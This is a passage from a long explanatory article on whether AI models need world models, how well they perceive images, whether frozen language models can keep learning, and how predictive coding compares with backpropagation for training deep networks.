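For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps must contain an estimate within about 0.105 of the truth. For goals of 5,001 steps, the limit is about 0.011. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would need an estimate within about 0.032 for goals of that length. A second theorem shows that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, no one can recover anything about the environment's probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is perfect.

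The theorem gives some support to the claim by LeCun and others that intelligent agents need world models, but not to their way of building those models, because it holds for any architecture and training method. If an agent built on a language model can reach enough long-range goals in some environment, it must contain a model of that environment, just as a robot trained on video would. The theorem doesn't show whether reading, watching or practice could produce an agent that competent.

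The result also applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent that works only with software has to model software but not falling cups. The model need not be a separate component that the agent consults when planning, and it can be badly wrong about rare events. The result also assumes a finite, unchanging and fully visible environment, which the real world is not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to a narrower range of goals.

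The orbit experiment doesn't contradict any of this, because that transformer only predicted positions and never had to achieve a goal. A pilot who knew only the shapes of orbits couldn't steer a spacecraft once its engine fired.

### What pictures add

Today's language models also learn from images, which partly answers the grounding objection. Their remaining mistakes on simple questions suggest that their visual perception is still weaker than their reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, written by researchers at Google, that people find easy. Some include pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated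 tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text.

The questions are not a fair sample of everyday tasks, because the researchers built them from ones that at least one model had already got wrong in May or June 2026. The share of visual errors also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. But two other benchmarks from autumn 2026 point the same way:

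- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive judgements about images. Perception caused 53 per cent of them, and abstract reasoning only 5 per cent. Most of the rest came from misjudging things that a picture only implies.
- *TuringSpace* (2026) used interactive versions of the puzzles with which websites tell people from bots. Misreading the screen caused 57 per cent of failures, and for every model the commonest mistake was misjudging depth. Models often misread even the results of their own actions.

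GPT-6 Astra outscored people on some spatial questions in *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgements about where objects are and how a scene changes when something moves. It answered 94 per cent of questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87 per cent for people. The gap was wider on questions that involved judging distances against a threshold, at 86 to 71 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions and apparently only two people took part. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model which learned mainly from text can have no grasp of space. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 of 21 visual abilities but trailed other models in the rest. The other eight models, which were tested earlier, all failed the same 16 per cent of the items.

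These benchmarks don't show whether the models' perception is weak because they learned from text first or because developers have put less work into it. In the second case, better training on images could fix the problem without a new design.

### What people write down and what they don't

Text conveys knowledge best when people had a reason to put it into words, as with facts, scientific laws, the rules of games and the usual consequences of ordinary actions. It works especially well for software, where commands and their results are already text. It works much worse for quantities that nobody records, such as how far a particular mug will slide when nudged. Motor skill is an extreme case. A cyclist constantly adjusts the handlebars as the bicycle leans but could not say by how much, and a manual that listed the angles would not help a beginner.

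A system can sometimes make up for this gap by calculating. A language model that knows Newton's law can write a program that applies it step by step, and will then predict an orbit far more precisely than any person could by intuition. Engineers also calculate when they design bridges. But a calculation needs a known law and measured starting conditions. For a new material or unfamiliar laboratory equipment, a person or a system has to take the measurements first, and a system that misjudges depth in a photograph may take them inaccurately.

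## Can a language model keep learning after it is trained?

A person who spends a week with an unfamiliar instrument gets better at using it, but a language model's parameters, also called its weights, are frozen and don't change with use. Only the text that the model receives changes: the conversation so far, its saved notes, and any documents that the surrounding software looks up. All of this has to fit in the context window, which limits how much text the model can take in at once. *Teaching AI to learn*, published in *Transformer*, compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

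Good notes might be enough for most jobs. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a context window of a million tokens, half of which it needs for its current task. If the model finishes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which can use the notes and shorten them. Longer documentation stays on disk until the model needs it. The numbers are invented, and 1,000 tokens is a generous allowance for notes on each task. The post acknowledges that current models are not very good at deciding what to write down, and that under this scheme a model only becomes more intelligent when the next version comes out.

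Byrnes thinks this approach solves the lesser problem of losing track of information. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills after the main training has ended, and it also includes developing the kind of expertise a person builds over 20 years in a profession. He says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years and do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

### Imitating someone who is learning

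In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model can't pick up this kind of learning by imitating a learner. His example is the deep Q-network of 2013, a program that learned to play Atari games by adjusting its weights as it played. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move in the record of one such program learning Breakout over a million steps. Its developers then freeze its weights and have it continue the record. The original program would keep improving and find strategies that appear nowhere in the record, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

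The program's later moves depend on weights that keep changing. To predict those moves, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the program's whole learning process in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. A predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program and choosing the one that produced the record, but training a transformer can only find the weights that make that transformer best fit the record. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, updating the weights as they go.

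Byrnes makes the same point about people. A model may be able to imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a new field.

Byrnes told readers not to conclude from this argument that language models are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that updates its weights while in use, whether or not such a system would work. But in the discussion that followed, he extended it to reinforcement learning, which he thinks also can't train a frozen network to stand in for a long-running learning algorithm.

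Since 2022, several groups have trained transformers on records of other agents learning, and have reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that the transformers may only have learned the other agents' strategies. He suggests an easy check, which is to end the records before the agent has mastered the game and see whether the transformer surpasses the level the agent had reached. One reader offered a paper as a counterexample, but later agreed that its graph didn't show a transformer doing this.

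Another reader tested a much smaller case by training a recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training records covered 50 choices, and the reader reported that the network went on learning correctly up to the hundredth. A frozen network can therefore continue some learning processes beyond the length of its training examples. But that rule requires only a count of tries and an average payout for each machine, whereas a deep Q-network's learning is spread over all its weights.

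### A model that has never met a matrix

Byrnes's best-known illustration is a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. Developers remove the subject, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. After training the model, they put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

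His reason is that a transformer can take only a limited number of steps in sequence. During a single forward pass, which produces one token, information only moves up through the layers. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 worked out, for this token or for earlier ones, but layer 4 can't use anything from layer 5. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without an understanding of matrix multiplication. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to get from one unfamiliar concept to the next. It can work through ten concepts before it has to produce a token, and for the next token it starts again from the first concept with the same weights. A student also starts with the first concept, but after a few weeks of study recognises the earlier ones at a glance.

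The reader who argued longest with Byrnes agreed that current models would fail this test. The reader's first reply was that a model can write its reasoning down. The last layer's result becomes a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore take a million steps in sequence. It might write a plain explanation of what a matrix does, which its early layers could absorb much more quickly than the textbook's version.

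Byrnes answered that the model's notes are no different from more textbook text. Textbooks already contain plain explanations, and a network that can't follow them won't be able to follow its own. Writing also conveys little of what the model computes. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while each layer computes thousands of numbers for every token. The reader accepted that this is a bottleneck but thought models might learn well enough despite it, because reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several of them, and detect when one hasn't helped.

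The reader's second reply was that stored activations could affect the next token in much the same way as a change in the weights. A transformer keeps some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At the full stop after a good explanation, the early layers might store a compact representation of the concept "matrix", which the model could look up when processing every later token. Another reader pointed out that the model can look up what a deep layer stored only once its processing of a later token has reached a similar depth, and that what the first layer stores contains almost no context.

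The last reply was that most research may not need new concepts as deep as linear algebra. AI researchers still have plenty of easier work to do with the well-developed concepts of computer science, statistics and machine learning. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code could finish an eight-hour programming task without learning anything, just by recombining what they already knew. The Riemann proof may also be recombination.

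Byrnes and his critic still disagree about whether any text could give a model with fixed weights a working grasp of a deep and unfamiliar subject. The answer may depend on how deep the subject is. Suppose each new concept is defined by two concepts from the level below. Spelling out a third-level concept in familiar terms then takes 2³, or 8, items. A tenth-level concept takes 1,024, and a twentieth-level concept takes more than a million. Someone who has properly learned each level has to handle only two items at a time. Real definitions share parts, which keeps the numbers lower, but the growth suggests that a model with fixed weights might be able to add only a few levels to a subject, though that is more than most research papers add.

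### Models that stop at 1930

Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, but several groups have trained models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. They gave models of this kind a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem.

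The models solved a few of the problems. One was shown a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Similar models trained on the modern web did far better, though the models trained on old text improved slowly with size. This is evidence that a model can use an unfamiliar notation that appears only in its context window. It provides little evidence for or against Byrnes's prediction, because alphabets and subtraction were already familiar in 1930.

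These models are also weak for reasons unrelated to new ideas. Their 260 billion tokens are less than a hundredth of the 30 trillion in a typical modern training set, and software had to read most of the text from scans of printed pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on uncorrected text from scans gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

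Later information also gets into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. Talkie picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model with a 1913 cutoff correctly answers a question about a later event, its training data probably included later text.

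Hassabis proposed the most famous test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in 2026. He suggested training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. "If yes, it's AGI," he said, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). He added that current systems only solve existing problems and don't produce new hypotheses of that quality, as HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports. But he expects models such as Gemini to be an essential part of a system that does. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI can rediscover scientific breakthroughs.

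Either result would be hard to interpret. By 1911 Einstein had already published the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and had calculated that gravity bends starlight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Deriving general relativity from this work would be extraordinary, but the model might have done it by connecting existing ideas, which would be consistent with Byrnes's argument. If the model failed, it might have been trained on too little text, since far less survives from before 1911 than a modern developer would use.

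How much help the model gets also matters. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then trained by reinforcement learning to reason about experiments that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But whoever chose those experiments knew they would overturn physics, which nobody knew in 1900. A good part of the work then was picking them out from all the other puzzling results.

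Historical discoveries aren't a fair test of modern models, because the models' training text includes the outcomes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this can matter. A 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, for example Einstein's relativity or Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent, about the same as guessing, with the names replaced. The test had only five cases, two of them made up. In the relativity case the model was always right even without the real names, perhaps because it recognised the physics.

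*InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on scientific questions taken from 30 papers. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended. The newer papers could also have been harder, and a lower score isn't a complete failure. Testing models on an invented science would avoid both the leaks and the remembered endings. Zhang (2026) designed such a test in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Models have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar physics, formulate them, make predictions and review the results. This test comes closer to Byrnes's thought experiment than any test on old books, particularly if the invented physics has many levels of concepts.

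### Changing the weights

If a frozen network can't learn enough, developers could let its weights change while it is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on one task and (w − 3)² on another. Training on the first task sets w to 1. Training on the second then moves w to 3, and the error on the first rises from 0 to 4. Training on both at once gives w = 2, with an error of 1 on each. If the network had a second weight reserved for the second task, both errors could be zero.

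Real networks have billions of weights, but they use the same weights for many skills. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to *Transformer*. In October, *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still stated that updating a language model usually overwrites earlier skills.

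Training on old and new data together is the safest remedy, and developers do something like it when they prepare a new version of a model. One reader of Byrnes's argument suggested treating a series of models as the learner. Each version can learn from text about the previous one and from its users' feedback. This produces lasting new knowledge, but it takes months, and people decide much of what the next version should learn.

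The other remedy is to add weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave a large table of weights W unchanged and add the product of two thin tables, so that the network uses

W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and eight columns, and A has eight rows and 4,096 columns, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. Training only B and A takes fewer computing resources than training W, and removing them restores the original model. *Transformer* compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

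Training B and A on every new document would still take time. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and produce the extra weights directly. The language model can then use what the document says without keeping the document in its context window. A reader cited this to Byrnes as evidence of rapid progress. Byrnes liked the idea but said it wasn't the kind of learning he meant, because storing a document's contents is different from building up a new way of understanding a subject.

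Google has tried changing the architecture with Nested Learning, a method from November 2025 that divides a network into parts that learn at different speeds. The fast parts adjust to new information immediately, while the slow parts preserve what the network has already learned. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests measured its memory rather than its ability to learn new skills in a realistic setting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the method's lead author, also doubted that it would be enough.

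On October 27, 2026, Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni described a follow-up that gives a model periods of "sleep". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains the procedure. While awake, the model holds new information in a fast, temporary memory. During sleep it takes no input. It first activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce the temporary memory's contents, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones. Then it generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them, and trains on the ones that remain.

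In one experiment the model learned to translate a series of languages it had never seen. Ordinary fine-tuning made models forget the earlier languages, but the sleeping model's performance on them hardly dropped. It also absorbed facts from documents better than fine-tuning did. Of the results covered here, these are the best against forgetting. Byrnes thinks a closed group of language models won't succeed in inventing useful concepts and training them into its own weights. The practice examples come close to that process, but translating, recalling facts and solving maths problems don't show whether a model has invented a concept.

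In November, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights directly, without further training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model could test each edit on practice problems before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its score on new maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Continual learning requires improvements to build on one another, but here every session started again from the original weights.

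GPT-6 Astra has produced a larger improvement in another model, raising that model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights. According to *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* in the Hindustan Times, Astra had fixed a known bug in a model thousands of times smaller than itself. Such a small edit probably brought out mathematical ability that the model already had. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra could do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments by people.

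A method that never caused forgetting would still create a problem for companies. People test a model for safety, build software around it and sometimes certify it, and that work applies to one set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of certification, rather than the price of computing, as the main drawback of learning during use. It proposes confining a model's updates so that the released file stays the same. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has similarly argued that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model has changed.

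Some companies update their models often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has trained its Composer model on its users' sessions and released updates as often as every five hours. According to Inc. Russia, the startup Trajectory sells a system that retrains open models on feedback from a customer's work, such as contract analysis. In both cases the model has a fairly narrow job, and users' reactions quickly show whether an update has made it worse.

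## What is predictive coding, and can it train large networks?

Predictive coding is one of the best-known ideas about how the brain could learn without backpropagation, the method used to train nearly every large network. People keep learning for decades without being retrained, and most researchers doubt that the brain does this by backpropagation. Researchers have also turned predictive coding into an algorithm for training artificial networks.

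### Predictions go down, errors come up

Predictive coding began as an idea about the eye. Neighbouring points in a scene are usually about equally bright, so the retina could work more efficiently by predicting each point from its surroundings and passing on only the difference. In 1999 Rao and Ballard applied the same principle to the whole visual cortex. In their model, each area predicts the activity of the area below it and receives only the errors in its predictions.

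Their model explained a known and puzzling finding that some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short bar but nearly stop responding when the bar extends beyond the small patch of the scene they monitor. If these neurons signal prediction errors, a long bar should produce little response, because a higher area that has detected the bar can predict its middle.

Schwiedrzik and Freiwald ran a more direct test on monkeys in 2017. They taught the monkeys that certain faces followed certain others, then changed the first face so that the second showed an unexpected person or an unexpected viewing angle. In a lower brain area that is sensitive mainly to angle, the response to a wrong angle soon faded, but the response to a wrong person lasted. The area seems to have been using predictions about identity from higher areas.

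The most disputed part of the theory is the subtraction. Predictable objects produce strong and increasingly abstract responses in higher areas, but if each area passed on only what the area above had failed to predict, a perfectly predictable object should disappear from those areas. Signals from higher areas can also strengthen the response to something an animal is paying attention to, whereas under the classic theory they would cancel it.

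In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained several versions of a predictive network on video, then compared the networks' internal activity in response to 515 photographs with brain scans of people looking at the same photographs. They made 14 comparisons between their main version, which doesn't subtract predictions, and two standard vision networks. The main version resembled the brain significantly more than the standard networks in seven comparisons and significantly less in none. The two versions that subtract predictions resembled the brain significantly more in two of their 28 comparisons and significantly less in 21.

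The main version produced brain-like representations without sending error signals between levels of the network. But versions that sent these signals also did well, so resemblance to the brain is weak evidence about how the brain learns.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made prediction error part of a much broader theory, the free-energy principle. The quantity that the brain is supposed to reduce is

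F = −log p(x) + D

where p(x) is the probability that the brain's model of the world gives to its sensory input x. The first term is large when the input is surprising. D, which is never negative, measures how far the brain's current beliefs about the causes of the input are from the best ones its model allows. As Potter and Rhodes (2026) explain in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, F becomes a sum of squared prediction errors under some simplifying assumptions, so predictive coding is a special case.

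The brain can reduce F by correcting its beliefs or by improving its model. It can also act, which changes x. In Friston's account, someone raises an arm by predicting how a raised arm would feel, and reflexes then move the arm until the feeling matches the prediction. This extension is called active inference, and it also treats an agent's goals as a kind of prediction.

The principle is hard to test because one can describe almost any behaviour as reducing free energy under some model. Friston regards it as a mathematical principle, and experiments can test only particular models built on it.

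### How the algorithm learns

Predictive coding as a learning algorithm starts from an energy, which is half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

E = ½(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_L²)

Each error ε is the difference between a layer's actual activity and the activity that the neighbouring layer predicts for it. When researchers train a network to classify images, the predictions usually run from the image towards the label, the opposite direction to the brain theory, but the mathematics is the same in both directions.

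Training on one example has two phases. In the first, the algorithm holds the input, the correct answer and all the weights fixed, and adjusts the activities of the neurons in between until the energy stops falling. In the second, it holds the activities fixed and changes each weight in proportion to the error at the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending neuron. Both quantities are available at the connection, which is why people call the rule local.

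Take the smallest possible chain, with one input neuron, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The input is 1, both weights are 1 and the target is 2. On a first pass the hidden activity is 1 and the output is 1, which is too low by 1. The energy, as a function of the hidden activity h, is

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(2 − h)²

At h = 1 the whole error is at the output. Raising h reduces that error but creates a new one, because h no longer matches what the input predicts. The energy is lowest at h = 1.5, where both errors are 0.5. The first weight then changes by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the second by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. (In practice both numbers are multiplied by a small learning rate.)

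Backpropagation leaves the hidden activity at 1. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the output error of 1, which gives a change of 1 for both weights.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. Backpropagation needs one pass forward and one pass back. A computer that simulates predictive coding has to move h towards 1.5 in small steps. With a step size of 0.1, h goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.18 and 1.244, and after 20 steps it has only reached 1.494.

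### When the two methods agree

In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that predictive coding can closely approximate backpropagation. One way to do this is to shrink the output error's contribution to the energy, so that the correct answer changes the network's activity only slightly. If that contribution is cut to one hundredth of its normal size in the chain, the hidden activity moves only to about 1.01, and the weight changes are 0.0099 and 0.0100. Multiplied by 100, they are 0.99 and 1.00, almost exactly what backpropagation gives.

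In 2020 Beren Millidge and colleagues extended the result from layered networks to any network that can be written as a graph of differentiable steps, including a transformer. Their version keeps every prediction at its value from the first pass. In the chain, the output error then stays at 1, the hidden error settles at 1, and both weights change by exactly 1. But Potter and Rhodes point out that with the predictions frozen, the first phase no longer minimises the original energy. The settled activities therefore no longer represent the network's best guess about the causes of its input. Much of the brain theory's appeal was that they did.

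A developer could use predictive coding to train a transformer to predict the next token of web text, and the result would still be a language model. It would have the same data and objective, so any limits that come from those would still apply. It would also run in the usual way. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that a network trained with predictive coding gives its answer in a single forward pass, so people can switch between predictive coding and backpropagation on the same model.

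If predictive coding makes exactly the same weight changes as backpropagation, it produces the same network. It might do so with less energy on suitable hardware, but it can improve what the network learns only when its weight changes differ from backpropagation's.

### Might it forget less?

The most promising disagreement concerns forgetting, the main obstacle to letting a language model's weights change while it is in use. Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024) illustrated forgetting with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish. One day the bear has an ear injury and hears nothing, but still smells the fish. It should change what it expects to hear but not what it expects to smell.

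One can calculate this for a network with a single hidden neuron between the sight of the river and the two expectations, with every weight at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Backpropagation lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.81, partly by weakening the connection from sight to the hidden neuron. Both expectations depend on that connection, so the expected smell also falls, from 1 to 0.90, even though it was correct.

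Predictive coding first lets the hidden activity settle at two-thirds, which would make the expected smell too weak. It therefore strengthens the connection to smell and weakens the others. The expected sound falls to 0.92, while the expected smell falls only to 0.99. Relative to how much it corrects the sound, predictive coding does about a third as much damage to the smell.

Song and colleagues reported benefits of this kind in small networks that learned continually or from one example at a time, but it is unclear how far they extend. Innocenti (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, writes that researchers have not consistently observed the algorithm's claimed advantages. In *ePC*, Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2026) searched for the best training settings and found that they were consistently the ones that made predictive coding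 behave most like backpropagation. Their tasks were ordinary image classification, where backpropagation works best, so this doesn't rule out an advantage in continual learning.

### Why depth was a problem

Until recently, predictive coding worked well only in networks with no more than about five to seven layers. Adding more layers made the results worse, whereas most of backpropagation's successes have come from deep networks.

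Goemaere and colleagues traced the problem to the small steps of the first phase. At the start, the only error is at the output. It reaches the layer below after one step, and it is multiplied by the step size at each layer it crosses. With a step size of 0.1, the signal is ten billion times weaker after ten layers. Computers usually store these activities with seven or eight significant digits, so adding such a small number changes nothing. The early layers may therefore hardly train at all. In some deep networks, the activities needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly.

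To fix this, they have the computer adjust the errors directly and work out the activities from them. The output then depends on every error at once, and a single backward pass reaches all the layers at full strength. In a 20-layer test, the network settled more than 100 times faster. But the backward pass runs through the whole network, as in backpropagation, so the computation is no longer local. Every step includes such a pass, so the method can't take less computation than backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues offer it as a way to simulate future chips, which would do the settling physically.

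In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) kept the small steps but made three changes. The first amplifies the error when it first reaches each layer, so that it doesn't die out. The second calculates each weight change from the layer's first-pass prediction, which the network has to store. The third stops a standard normalisation technique from adjusting itself during the settling phase.

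The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Images | Network | Standard predictive coding | Modified version | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 layers | 86.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 | Goemaere and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 layers | 76.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 | Goemaere and colleagues |
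| CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | 53.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 | Goemaere and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 layers | 22.8 | 68.5 | 69.9 | Goemaere and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 layers | 76.2 | 93.3 | 92.7 | Qi and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15 layers | 22.9 | 53.0 | 53.2 | Qi and colleagues |

The modified versions nearly close the gap with backpropagation, but not in every test. On CIFAR-100 with nine layers, for example, Goemaere and colleagues got 61.4 per cent accuracy, against 66.3 for backpropagation. Standard predictive coding was unstable in their own 18-layer tests, so they took its 18-layer figures from an earlier benchmark.

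Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) set a much higher record for depth, using a method called μPC to train networks of up to 128 layers. Each layer in these networks adds its result to its input. In a simple case where the result is as large as the input, the squared size of the activity doubles at every layer, growing by a factor of 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, over 128 layers. μPC divides each addition by roughly the square root of the number of layers, which reduces the growth to a factor of about (1 + 1/128)¹²⁸, or 2.7.

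With this change, the 128-layer network classified about 98 per cent of handwritten digits correctly after five passes through the data, and about 89 per cent of pictures of clothing after fewer than 15. Developers could also tune the step sizes on a small network and reuse them on a large one, saving a lot of expensive trial and error.

However, the tasks were very easy. In the experiments of Goemaere and colleagues, a standard predictive coding network with four layers also reached 98 per cent on the digits, so the results showed that deep training is stable but not that it is useful. The 128-layer networks took one settling step per hidden layer for every batch of images.

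In wide, shallow networks, μPC's energy approaches the ordinary training loss, and its weight changes approach those of backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear network. The match was close at the start of training when the network was about 32 times as wide as it was deep, but it broke down in large networks as training went on. Their deepest networks trained well despite being only four times as wide as they were deep, so agreement with backpropagation can't fully explain why μPC works.

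Deep, narrow networks are still hard to train with standard predictive coding. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) has each layer keep a running total of its past errors, so the correction grows the longer an error persists. Seely and Gould report that this matches backpropagation at every combination of width and depth they tried, up to 128 layers, with only local updates. If that holds on harder tasks, it will remove one of the main objections to predictive coding, because this method keeps its updates local, unlike the fast version by Goemaere and colleagues.

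### How far it has got with language

Text adds another difficulty, at least for networks that read it one piece at a time and carry a memory forward. When such a network makes a mistake, the cause may be something it stored many steps earlier. Standard predictive coding treats the previous memory state as fixed, so it doesn't use the mistake to train the network to store something else at that earlier step.

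Potter and Rhodes added a running record of how each weight has influenced the memory so far. On a test of repeating digits after a ten-step delay, the standard method got about 40 per cent right, while the new method got 99.99 per cent right, the same as backpropagation.

They then tried it on language in one of the largest experiments of this kind. A network with 1.3 million trainable parameters learned to predict Wikipedia articles one byte at a time. It needed 1.865 bits per byte on average, compared with 1.864 for backpropagation and 2.020 for standard predictive coding. A network with 13.4 million trainable parameters learned to translate from English to French and scored 20.23 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Backpropagation scored 20.29 and standard predictive coding 4.75.

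These results are very close to backpropagation's, but the networks are tiny. Talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, is far from the frontier, yet it has 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the translation network. The translation network was trained on 500,000 pairs of sentences, or at most 64 million tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens learns from nearly half a million times as much text.

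The running record would also become very large in a bigger network. If a memory has n neurons, all connected to one another, the record has about n³ entries, or a billion for a thousand neurons. Potter and Rhodes avoided this by having each memory neuron feed back only to itself. A transformer doesn't carry this sort of memory from token to token, so it wouldn't need the record. But predictive coding would have to work through many layers of attention, and Qi and colleagues left even small transformers to future work.

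*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of another local method on larger language models, transformers with 125 million to 400 million parameters. Each block of layers learned to predict the next token by itself, and the later blocks barely improved on what they received from the earlier ones. This suggests that local learning could get harder as language models grow, though the test didn't involve predictive coding, in which errors do travel between layers.

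The equivalence results suggest that predictive coding could work at large scale, and nothing in the mathematics rules it out. But on today's chips it costs more than backpropagation to reach about the same result, so a company with a fixed budget has little reason to try it. Innocenti concludes that predictive coding will need new hardware and more capable architectures to compete, and thinks it quite possible that local algorithms will scale up only on non-digital chips.

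### Would new chips change this?

Conventional chips constantly move numbers between memory and processors, which takes time and energy. A chip designed for predictive coding could keep each weight next to the circuit that uses it. If the circuits were analogue, they could settle by themselves, as a mass on a spring comes to rest, and the many small steps of the settling phase would no longer matter. Nobody has built such a chip, according to Goemaere and colleagues.

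*Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) proposes a digital design with one small processor for each neuron. The processors run in parallel, and each handles its own connections one at a time. For fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons, an update would take on the order of 2,000 clock cycles, whereas a single processor would need about a million to go through the connections between two layers.

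The title overstates what Oh has shown. Oh compares the design with a processor that handles one connection at a time, while the graphics chips that train language models handle thousands at once. The evidence that the design learns comes from a software simulation with five simple mathematical functions, and Oh tested the network on the same points it had trained on. Oh did take a small network as far as a chip layout that passed the standard design checks.

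The design also saves space by providing no way to read most of the weights out of the chip. That might suit a robot that has to adapt to ice or gravel on its own. But a model trained on such a chip couldn't be copied onto thousands of machines, and being able to do that is one of the main advantages software has over brains.

### Predicting the wrong thing

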